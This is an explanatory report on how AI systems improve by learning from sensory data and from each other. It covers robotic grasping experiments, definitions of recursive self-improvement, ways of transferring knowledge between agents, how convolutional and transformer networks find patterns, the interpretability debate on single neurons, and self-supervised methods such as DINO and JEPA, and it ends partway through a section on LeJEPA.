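# How AI Systems Improve by Learning from Sensory Data and from Other AI Systems

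## What does self-improvement by learning mean?

An AI system improves by learning when data change what it has stored and it does its task better afterwards. The data can come from the world, through a camera, a microphone or the sensors in a robot's joints, or from another AI system that has learned something useful. Learning by one route can provide data for the other. For example, a robot that has learned to pick up cups leaves records that other robots can learn from, and those robots then collect data on objects the first robot never saw. Both routes use mostly the same methods, which a single example can introduce.

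### A robot arm that learns to grasp

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a group of robot arms at Google that learned to pick household and office objects out of metal bins. Each arm had one camera looking over its shoulder. The main part of the system is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that store what the network has learned. The network takes in a camera image and a proposed movement of the gripper. Through many layers of multiplication and addition, it estimates the probability that making this movement and then closing the gripper will pick something up.

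The numbers that stand for an input partway through a network are the network's representation of it. The input itself is just the brightness and colour of pixels. A few layers later, the numbers have to encode something like "the gripper is here, a stapler is there", because the network never receives the camera's position and has to infer the geometry from the picture.

Before training, the output is worthless. To improve it, the designers need a measure of how wrong it is, which is the loss. Levine and colleagues used a standard one, cross-entropy. Write p for the predicted probability of success, and ℓ for what happened (1 if the grasp succeeded, 0 if it failed). Then

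loss = −[ℓ · log p + (1 − ℓ) · log(1 − p)]

Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. If the network outputs 0.9 and the grasp fails, the loss is about 2.3. If it outputs 0.6 and the grasp fails, the loss is only 0.9, and if it outputs 0.9 and the grasp succeeds, the loss is 0.1.

Calculus then gives the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. To reduce the loss, gradient descent replaces each weight w with w − η · ∂loss/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats this with the next batch of examples, without anyone telling the network what a stapler is.

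The arms produced their own success labels. If the fingers stayed more than a centimetre apart after closing, something was probably between them. That test missed thin objects, so the system also compared photos of the bin taken before and after the arm dropped whatever it was holding. A check that separates good outputs from bad ones is called a verifier. During collection, people only swapped the objects in the bins and turned the system on.

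A system's policy maps what it observes to what it does next. In this case, the policy combined the network's predictions with a small search. The software drew 64 candidate movements, scored them with the network, kept the best 6, and drew 64 new ones from the region around those. After three such rounds, it sent the best-scoring movement to the motors. The whole cycle ran two to five times a second. The network's weights change during training but stay fixed during use, when the system only computes with them.

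Levine and colleagues alternated between collecting grasp attempts with robot arms and refitting the network. The arms began with random movements, which produced about half of the roughly 800,000 attempts. The rest used the latest network, which the team refitted four times over two months. The success rate during collection rose from 10–20% to around 70%. On new objects, the finished system failed in 20 of 100 attempts, compared with 35 for a hand-engineered system with a depth camera and 69 for random grasping.

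Networks trained on more of the attempts failed less often. A network trained on the first eighth failed 47.5% of the time over 30 grasps from a bin. The failure rate was 36.7% with a quarter of the attempts, 25.0% with half, and 17.5% with all of them. Each doubling of the data removed between 7 and 12 percentage points, so each further point took many more grasps than the one before. The amount of data may not explain all of the improvement, because the later attempts were also longer and more often successful.

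Training data also have to resemble the conditions of use, so collecting more of the same data would not remove every limit. Every training grasp took place on a flat surface, so Levine and colleagues expected the system to do badly on shelves and in narrow cubbies, or on a robot of a very different build.

### Three things people call self-improvement

The term "self-improvement" is used for three quite different kinds of change: learning from one's own attempts, learning from others' attempts, and redesigning the learning system itself. The robot arms got better at grasping in the first two ways. Between 6 and 14 arms were running at any time, and their attempts all trained one network, so each arm also benefited from attempts made by the others. Any redesign of the network, the loss or the drop test was done by people.

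*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines learning from one's own experience for agents that run on large language models. Such an agent consists of the model's weights and a scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. The agent improves itself if running it produces a signal (an outcome, a critique, a proposed edit) that makes a lasting change to the weights or the scaffold. A chatbot that retains a correction only until the conversation ends does not meet this definition.

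The same survey uses a stricter standard in its history section, where it calls Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program a learning system but not a self-improving one, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed however well it played. The grasping arms wouldn't count as self-improving by that standard either. They would count under the formal definition, if it is extended from language models to robots, because it allows an outside training procedure as long as the agent generated the data. The looser definition seems better for this subject, since the stricter one would exclude nearly every system that learns.

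Learning from other systems needs its own measure, because a group can improve on average while some of its members gain nothing or get worse. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the collaboration gain, which is an agent's performance on its own tasks after the exchange minus the performance it would have reached alone. The gain is negative if the agent would have done better alone. For one grasping arm, measuring the gain would mean comparing a network trained on every arm's attempts with a network trained only on that arm's attempts.

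Other systems design or code their successors. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to I. J. Good, who speculated in 1966 about machines that design better machines, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be beneficial. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) listed 39 practical cases by October 2023, including language models that search for better network designs and debug code. Lists like this tend to mix such systems with ones that learn from experience. Woodside's, for example, includes a DeepMind system that generated data for its own retraining.

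Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, imagine a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to its training data improves the arm. The rule that picks which failed grasps need correcting is part of the learning procedure, and whoever or whatever revises that rule is the improver. Recursive self-improvement begins only when the improver gets better and uses that gain to produce its own next improvement. In the robot studies they reviewed, Luo and colleagues found evidence of better behaviour, benefits to later learners and better learning procedures, but no experiment that isolated a gain due to recursion.

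So a system can become much more capable without becoming any better at improving. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents in general in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 scale, described in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction. On this scale, "weak" recursive self-improvement optimises performance within a fixed framework and inevitably runs into diminishing returns, while "strong" recursive self-improvement improves the ability to improve. The grasping results do look like diminishing returns, but one curve is weak evidence that they are inevitable, and the claim leaves open how far a system can improve before the returns run out.

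This report covers how AI systems learn from experience and from other systems. AI that does AI research is a separate route to improvement, and the report considers it only for its effect on the pace of progress. The two routes sometimes overlap, as in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), where agents pool their experience while redesigning themselves.

### What one system can pass to another

AI systems can sometimes copy a learned skill into another system, which a person who has learned to ride a bicycle cannot do for someone else. They can also pass on what they have learned in several other ways, each with its own prerequisite.

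- With weights or gradients, one system hands over the numbers it has learned, or the changes it would make to them, and the receiver must have the same arrangement of weights, because a number copied into a differently built network means nothing there.
- Recorded experience consists of logs of what a system observed, what it did and how it turned out, and it is useful to a receiver with compatible sensors and actions.
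- A system can also pass on its outputs, as in distillation, where a student trains on a teacher's answers or output probabilities; the two must take the same kind of input and give answers in the same form, but their insides can differ completely.
- Written lessons are rules, tips or procedures in text or code, and the receiver must be able to read them, have a related task, and have the tools that they mention.
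- Judgments of quality are scores or preferences that one system assigns to another's attempts, and they help only if both systems' tasks have the same standard of a good result.

Yang and colleagues give a banking example of a written lesson, in which one bank's agent learns that three failed one-time codes lock an account for 30 minutes. Another bank's agent can use that lesson without seeing any customer records, if its own system locks accounts the same way. For judgments of quality, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes training in which an AI model supplies the preference labels that human raters would otherwise have to write.

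The channels also differ greatly in how much data they send. In the systems that Yang and colleagues compare, a set of small add-on weights came to about 76 megabytes per round of exchange, while edits to a library of written skills took 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes for a whole run. Text takes little bandwidth to send, and almost any system that can read can use it. However, the sender and receiver need to do similar work. According to *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), methods for sharing memory between agents assume that the agents do the same, similar or cooperating tasks.

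Yang and colleagues list three conditions that favour a transfer: the tasks are related, the item is new to the receiver, and the receiver has the concepts and tools that the item refers to. They are right to call these heuristics, since distant tasks sometimes share a strategy. The first two conditions tend to conflict, because an agent with exactly the same job as yours can use everything you know but has probably found out most of it already.

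### Early attempts

Researchers compared ways for agents to learn from one another long before deep learning became dominant. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compared simulated agents that learned alone with agents that shared what they were sensing, the episodes they had experienced, or the policies they had learned. Sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but required communication. Sharing sensations helped only if the receiving agent could use them efficiently.

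The best-known attempt with physical robots was RoboEarth, a European project that ran from December 2009 to November 2013. TU/e's *RoboEarth*, a page from a partner university in Eindhoven, gives the project's goal as letting robots "benefit from the experience of other robots". In CORDIS's *A new World Wide Web strictly for robots*, an interview by the European Commission's research news service, project researcher Markus Waibel described the problem: "each robot is an island", and when a robot goes out of service, everything it has learned is lost.

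*A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) explains the design through a hospital scenario. Robot A serves a patient a drink, logs where it found the bottle and the bed, and uploads its map, object models and an "action recipe" to a shared database. Robot B, which has never done the task, downloads them as a starting point. The recipe contains steps such as moving to a place or grasping an object, and each robot needs its own program for each step. Most robot data at the time worked only on identical hardware, and the project got around this by keeping these programs separate from the recipe. This meant that people still had to program the basic skills by hand.

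In one demonstration, two types of football-playing robot with different wheels and software took turns in a maze of 48 squares. Each robot downloaded a table rating how promising each move was from each square, updated it as it moved through the maze, and uploaded it again. After several rounds, every robot could follow the shortest path by using the table. In another demonstration, a robot arm with accurate sensing pulled at a cupboard door until it worked out the door's radius and axis of rotation. A second robot with poorer sensors downloaded those values and used them to open the door.

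Waibel and colleagues presented these as demonstrations of feasibility and warned that more information does not automatically make a robot perform better. The roboticist Hod Lipson made a bolder claim in 2018, that "machine teaching", in which AI systems train other AI systems, could be the fastest-growing trend in AI. His claim is about how common the practice would become and leaves open how much the receiving systems would gain.

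The cupboard door example shows that a robot can improve without adding new information to the shared database. The accurate arm learned the radius and the axis by pulling on a real door and measuring how the door pulled back. The second robot downloaded them and could then do something it couldn't do before, but the database still held only what the first arm had measured, and more downloads would not have added to it. Pooling can do somewhat better than copying, as in the maze, where each robot's run added to a route map that the others could use. Even there, some robot had to go up to each blocked square and sense it before it could be recorded in the table. In the grasping experiment, the robots got information from the outside world 800,000 times, each time an arm closed its gripper and either picked something up or didn't. When AI systems repeatedly learn from themselves and from one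 another, where does the new information come from?

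## How does a deep network find patterns in sensory data?

An AI system receives new information about the world through its sensors, as numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high is a list of 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. No single number indicates whether the photo shows a stapler. If someone moves the stapler a few pixels to the left, many of the numbers change, but the photo still shows a stapler. A deep network, which is one with many layers, determines whether a stapler is present by first detecting small local patterns in the numbers, then patterns made of those patterns.

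### From pixels to a decision

The classic way to detect local patterns is convolution. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

A 3×3 filter whose columns are −1, 0 and 1 detects vertical edges where an image gets brighter from left to right. On a greyscale patch whose columns have brightness 0, 0 and 9, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 9, so the three rows total 27. On a patch of uniform brightness c, each row gives −c + 0 + c = 0. An edge that gets darker from left to right gives a negative number, and most networks then replace negative numbers with zero. Without this or a similar step, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

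Gradient descent can find the −1, 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose them. Convolution makes this much easier by using the same filter everywhere. A layer of 1,000 units, each connected to every number in the photograph, would need about 150.5 million weights. A layer of 64 filters, each covering 3×3 pixels in three colours, needs 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights. This reduces memory use, but more importantly, it lets the network learn from fewer examples. A filter that has learned to detect edges from the top left corner of some photos also works in the bottom right, whereas the fully connected layer would have to learn about edges separately in each place.

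A single 3×3 filter covers very little of the image. A filter in the second layer combines a 3×3 block of outputs from the first layer, each of which depends on 3×3 pixels, so its output depends on an area 5 pixels wide. Each further layer adds one pixel on each side, so the width after L layers is 2L + 1, and it would take 112 layers to span the photograph. Designers reduce the number of layers needed by shrinking the grid between some of them, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 block. One step on the smaller grid then covers two pixels.

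By the time it reaches its last layer, the network has reduced the photo to a representation of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The last layer computes a score for each possible answer as a weighted sum of these numbers. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 3 for "stapler", 1 for "cup" and 0 for "brush" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

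### Patches instead of filters

The design of a convolutional network assumes, before any training, that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) largely removed these assumptions in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their vision transformer borrows its design from language models and treats pieces of an image like words.

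The system cuts a 224×224 photo into 196 square patches of 16×16 pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector. It then adds a second learned vector for the patch's position, because later layers would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set.

Those layers relate the patches to one another by attention. From each patch's vector, a layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, using three learned matrices. The new vector for patch i is a weighted average of the values of all the patches:

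zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ, where the weights aᵢⱼ are the softmax over j of qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. If the query of a patch that contains an ear matches the key of a patch that contains a tail, the ear patch's new vector will include a lot of information from the tail patch. This can happen in the first layer even if the two patches are at opposite ends of the picture. Using individual pixels instead of patches would take about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer, compared with about 38,000 for the 196 patches. The network computes its answer from one extra vector that passes through all the layers along with the patches.

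A vision transformer starts training with no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn this from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photos, their models were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 303 million training images, the order reversed. Their largest model then reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same images, and used about a quarter of the computing time. So convolution's built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related helps when data is limited, but it stops being an advantage once there is enough data for a network to learn the same thing.

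Data from other senses needs some conversion first. A microphone records air pressure thousands of times a second. Software usually cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window, producing a picture with time on one axis and pitch on the other. Networks designed for images can process this picture with little modification, though the fit isn't perfect because shifting a pattern along the time axis only changes when the sound happens, while shifting it along the pitch axis changes the pitch and perhaps the meaning. Some touch sensors use a camera behind a soft gel that deforms on contact, so their output is already an image. Others produce a grid of pressures or a handful of forces. A robot's joint angles form a short list of numbers, which a learned matrix can turn into a vector of the same length as the one for an image patch.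 Attention can then relate the position of a wrist to the part of the photo that contains the cup.

### How an error reaches the first layer

Gradient descent requires calculating how the loss changes with each weight, including those many layers from the output. Backpropagation does this by starting at the output and working backwards.

The network that predicts whether a grasp will succeed turns a final score into a probability p, and the cross-entropy loss changes with that score at a rate of p − ℓ. If the network outputs 0.9 and the grasp fails, the rate is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. If the score includes 0.5 times the output of an edge filter, the loss changes with that output at a rate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The filter's output is a sum of weights times pixels, so the rate for each weight is 0.45 times the pixel under it. (If the filter's output was negative and became zero, the rate is zero.) The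 filter is applied at every position in the image, so each weight's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all positions. With more layers, there are more multiplications along each route from a weight to the loss and more routes to add up, but a single backward sweep still gives the gradient for every weight.

The 0.5 is a weight in a later layer, but it determines how much the early filter changes. The change to that weight depends in turn on the filter's output. A filter gets no correction if later layers don't use it, and later layers can't use fur to recognize a cat if no filter responds to fur. Early and late layers therefore have to develop together. The correct answer ℓ can come from a human label, a robot's own sensors or the image itself.

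To see what a network has learned, researchers search for the images that make a given unit respond most strongly. In networks trained on photographs, units near the input typically respond to edges and patches of colour, units in the middle to textures and simple shapes, and units near the output to objects such as faces and wheels. The visual cortex of primates shows a similar progression. Such findings need controls, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares them to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Several common methods for explaining networks give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

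### Why depth helps

In principle, a network with one very wide layer between input and output can represent almost any function, but learning that function from a realistic number of examples is difficult. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) notes that images vary in about 50 independent ways by one estimate, and that learning an arbitrary function of 50 variables would take more than 10²⁰ examples. Networks need only millions, so images must have a structure that makes the task far easier than the worst case. Cagnetta and colleagues suppose that this structure is a hierarchy of parts, and they built an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, to work out what that would imply.

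This model generates each example from its class label. A class such as "cat" expands into s high-level parts, each part expands into s smaller parts, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom row of d = s^L features and has to predict the class. Each symbol (a class or a part) above the bottom row has m alternative expansions, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms, much as an ear can appear in a picture as several arrangements of edges. They choose the expansions at random, but no two symbols share one, so the bottom row always determines the class.

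Take 8 classes, 8 synonyms per symbol, pairs of parts (s = 2) and three levels. Producing one input takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 expansions with 8 choices each, which makes 8 × 8⁷, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. In the experiments, networks with one layer between input and output learned the task only after training on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. For convolutional networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels, the number of training examples needed was close to

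P* ≈ n_c · m^L

where n_c is the number of classes. That comes to 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here. A fourth level would multiply this by 8, to about 33,000, while the number of possible inputs would jump to around 280 trillion.

A counting argument explains the formula. Two synonyms stand for the same part, so they should appear equally often in each class, and a network could identify them by their correlations with the labels. To do this, it needs enough examples for those correlations to stand out from chance. Let v be the number of different symbols at each level. Then mv different low-level groups can appear at a given spot, and there are m^L ways to get down to that spot from a given class. A typical group accounts for m^L/(mv) of these ways, and because the rules are random, the signal (the relative differences between groups) is about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). In a training set of P examples, about P/(n_c·m·v)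 belong to a given class and show a given group at that spot, so random sampling makes the measured frequencies vary by about 1/√(P/(n_c·m·v)). Setting this variation equal to the signal cancels the mv and gives P = n_c·m^L.

Once a network maps all synonyms for "ear" to the same representation, the next layer receives a shorter and simpler input, and can do the same for "head". Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much each layer's representation changed. The layers became insensitive to the swaps at the training set size where the test error fell. This happened at about the same training set size for all levels of the hierarchy, rather than for the lowest level first.

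Depth alone is not enough for a network to find patterns. When researchers set the rules so that each low-level group was equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The data still had its part-whole structure, but gradient descent had no link between low-level groups and classes to start from.

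These results came from experiments and an approximate calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, then proved that roughly m^L examples are enough for a deep convolutional network. Their network groups its inputs exactly as the hierarchy does, and they train it one layer at a time, whereas practitioners train all layers at once. They did not prove the other half of the conjecture, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for a different type of hierarchy, without requiring the network to match the hierarchy in advance. It suggests that much of deep learning's success comes from training sets with a very large number of detailed labels, and not only from clever learning from scratch.

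### Does this hold for real photographs?

Cagnetta and colleagues tried their formula on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in 10 classes. With three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what a modern network needs. This is weak support, since they chose numbers of levels and synonyms that seemed reasonable, and a range this wide would probably include the right answer anyway. The evidence is stronger for text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast a language model's loss falls with more data, using only quantities measured from the text.

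A more telling test uses diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from images. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photos and had a diffusion model remove it. With a little noise, only details changed. As they added more, the class of the picture stayed the same up to a threshold and then suddenly changed, so that a dog might become a jaguar. Beyond the threshold, some details survived as parts of the new object. The jaguar had the dog's paws and ears, and in another picture a sofa's armrests became a car's headlights.

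This is what the hierarchy predicts. The class sits at the top of the tree, and above a certain noise level the information about it that reaches the bottom is lost all at once, while low-level features fade gradually. Simpler mathematical models of data that have classes but no hierarchy of parts do not reproduce the surviving details. To measure this over thousands of images, Sclocchi and colleagues compared how a separate convolutional network represented the old and new pictures. Similarity in the last layer dropped sharply about halfway through the noising process, while similarity in the first layers declined smoothly. The measurement assumes that early layers represent small features and late layers large ones, so it can't independently prove that.

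The diffusion results make it likely that photographs have parts within parts and that networks learn this structure, but they don't confirm the sample-size formula. The parts of a real cat also move, overlap and hide one another, whereas the model's parts stay in fixed places and never overlap. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) presents the tree as a description of an image's meaningful content rather than its pixels, so it is hard to determine m and L for an actual dataset.

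### Does a single neuron have a single meaning?

Even if later layers build objects out of parts, most researchers thought for years that it was a mistake to expect one unit, or neuron, for each part. The AI company Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The stock example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, and studied that instead.

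In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and others had misread this evidence. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape common to cats' faces and cars. He also retrained InceptionV1 on the same data and at the same size, but with architectural improvements since developed for other reasons. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he rates 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer as easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

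Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He says much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons expanding to detect related patterns. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He warns that the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing".

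Other work in 2026 points the same way. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations in terms of neurons can be as compact as those in terms of sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to a language model's output instead of what activates it. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron is active when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated inputs while having a consistent effect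 on the output, so part of the dispute is about which of the two to measure.

It's less clear how far this makes whole networks understandable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also acknowledge that some neurons really are mixed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that has to describe 286,000 neurons is not simple, even if each description is. Chris Potts of Stanford,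 quoted in *Media Monitor*'s summary, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings is understood.

The claim that individual neurons usually respond to an arbitrary mix of features now looks wrong, at least for recent language models. There is less new evidence for image networks, and most of it is one researcher's judgement of one architecture. The account of depth doesn't depend on whether this claim is true, because Cagnetta and colleagues measured whole layers, and a layer can represent "ear" consistently whether it uses one neuron or fifty.

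### Shortcuts

A network can get the right answer from an irrelevant pattern. If most photos of cows show grass, detecting grass lowers the loss, and nothing in gradient descent favors detecting the cow instead. The counting argument for the Random Hierarchy Model applies here too, because a network can learn from any small pattern that is more common in one class than in others, whether or not it is part of the object.

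The best-known version of this objection is that convolutional networks classify images by texture and mostly ignore shape. The evidence included pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, which many networks labelled "elephant". But this test only shows which cue a network favours when the two disagree. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured how much networks and people relied on shape, texture and colour by suppressing each in turn. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small regions. Vision transformers and newer convolutional networks relied on it considerably less.

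That answers the texture objection for everyday photos, but not for every use. In the same study, networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite images relied more on texture. Relying on texture may be quite reasonable for satellite images, since a wheat field has a texture but no particular shape. The features a network relies on seem to depend largely on which ones are useful in its training data.

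A network that relies on local shape may also be taking a milder shortcut, recognising a cat from an ear and a paw without checking that they are in the right places. And removing texture from a whole picture doesn't test whether the network was using the object or the background. That test requires pictures of objects against unusual backgrounds, such as cows on a beach. Adding such pictures to the training data is also the most direct way to stop a network from relying on the background, because grass then no longer predicts the label "cow".

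## How can a network learn from images and video without labels?

People had to label each of ImageNet's 1.3 million photos, and most of the world's images and video have no labels. Self-supervised learning makes the training targets from the data itself, for example by hiding part of a picture and training the network to predict it. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a network could identify two patterns of edges as the same part because both appeared equally often in each class. Without labels, the network can use the rest of the picture instead. If both patterns stand for an ear, both will tend to appear near a paw.

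Researchers usually use labels to test a network that was trained without them. They freeze the network's weights, train a small classifier on its representations with labelled pictures, and measure the classifier's accuracy. Because the network's weights are frozen, the labels don't change its representations.

### Matching two views of one picture

In contrastive learning, software makes two "views" of each photo by cropping it at random and altering its colours. The network, which researchers call an encoder, turns each view into a representation. Training then makes the two views of a photo more similar to each other than to views of other photos. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, divided by a small constant. For one view, the loss is

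loss = −log [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) ]

where s₊ is its similarity to the matching view and each sⱼ is its similarity to a view of a different photo. This is the cross-entropy loss for picking the matching view out of a line-up. Suppose the scaled similarity is 4 for the matching view and 1 for each of three others. Then exp(4) is about 54.6 and the other three terms add up to about 8.2, so the probability of the right match is 54.6 / 62.8 = 0.87 and the loss is 0.14.

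If training rewarded only similarity between matching views, the encoder could get a perfect score by giving every picture the same representation, which would be useless. This failure is called representation collapse. It is different from model collapse, which can happen when models train repeatedly on model-made data. The non-matching photos prevent representation collapse here because identical representations would make all four similarities equal, so the probability would be 0.25 and the loss would rise to 1.39.

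This protection takes a lot of computing resources because the encoder must compare each photo with many others at every step. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, note that this requires either very large batches or a stored bank of earlier representations. The loss also treats two photos of different cups as a mismatch, although a useful representation should place them close together.

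### Learning from an average of one's own past

Caron and colleagues' own method, DINO, needs no mismatched pairs. It uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. Software cuts each photo into two large crops, which typically cover more than half of it, and several small ones. The teacher processes only the large crops and the student processes all of them. Each network ends in a long list of scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities over categories that nobody has defined. For each pair of different crops, the loss is

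loss = −Σₖ Pₜ(k) · log Pₛ(k)

where Pₜ(k) and Pₛ(k) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for category k. If the teacher processes most of a dog and the student processes only its ear, the student's loss falls when the ear produces the same output as the dog.

Only the student learns by gradient descent. After each step, the teacher's weights θₜ move slightly towards the student's weights θₛ:

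θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

Here λ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so the teacher never moves more than 0.4% of the way toward the student in one step. DINO's teacher is a running average of the student's past weights, whereas ordinary distillation uses a separate, already trained model. Caron and colleagues found that the averaged network did better than the student throughout training, so the student always had a somewhat better target to learn from. When they copied the student's latest weights into the teacher instead, training failed.

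DINO can collapse in two ways. For every picture, either the same category gets nearly all the probability, or all categories become equally likely. Centering prevents the first by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores. Sharpening prevents the second by dividing the teacher's scores by a smaller number than the student's before the softmax. Two scores that differ by 0.1 give probabilities in a ratio of about 2.7 to 1 in the student, and up to 12 to 1 in the teacher. Each measure on its own encourages the opposite kind of collapse, so DINO needs both. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) tested this by removing the centering, and DINO collapsed.

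DINO's best network reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a simple classifier on top. A smaller one reached 77.0%, compared with 79.8% for a network of the same design trained on labels. DINO did better at locating objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that the regions highlighted by DINO's attention scored 45.9 for overlap with the true outlines of objects, compared with 27.3 for a network trained on labels. Learning to predict a label such as "cow" doesn't require a network to find the cow's outline, especially if the grass in the image is enough to predict the label.

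### Predicting what is hidden

Masked reconstruction hides some of a picture's patches, and the network has to fill them in. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a second network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. If M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ the true pixels of patch i and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones, then

loss = (1/|M|) · Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖², summed over the patches in M

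Collapse isn't a danger in this case, because if the encoder gave every picture the same representation, the decoder couldn't distinguish a beach from a kitchen and the loss would be large. But the loss counts every pixel, including ones that can't be predicted. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to have brightness 0 or 10, the best prediction is 5, which is never right. The network uses some of its capacity on such texture, which rarely matters for recognition.

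A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. One encoder processes the visible part. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, processes the whole picture and provides the targets. A predictor then estimates the target yₖ for each of K hidden blocks:

loss = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖₁

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. An encoder can leave the exact position of each blade of grass out of its representation, so the predictor doesn't have to predict it. But an encoder could also leave out everything else and always output the same numbers, which would make the loss zero. Like DINO, JEPAs try to prevent this by sending no gradient through the targets and changing the target encoder only slowly. This usually works, but the loss itself doesn't rule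 out collapse.

### Can the loss itself rule out collapse?

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the design of such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They distinguish complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly the same representation, from dimensional collapse, where the representations vary in only a few of the available directions. Their own method drops the teacher and the blocked gradients and adds a penalty called SIGReg:

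loss = (1 − λ) · (disagreement between views) + λ · SIGReg

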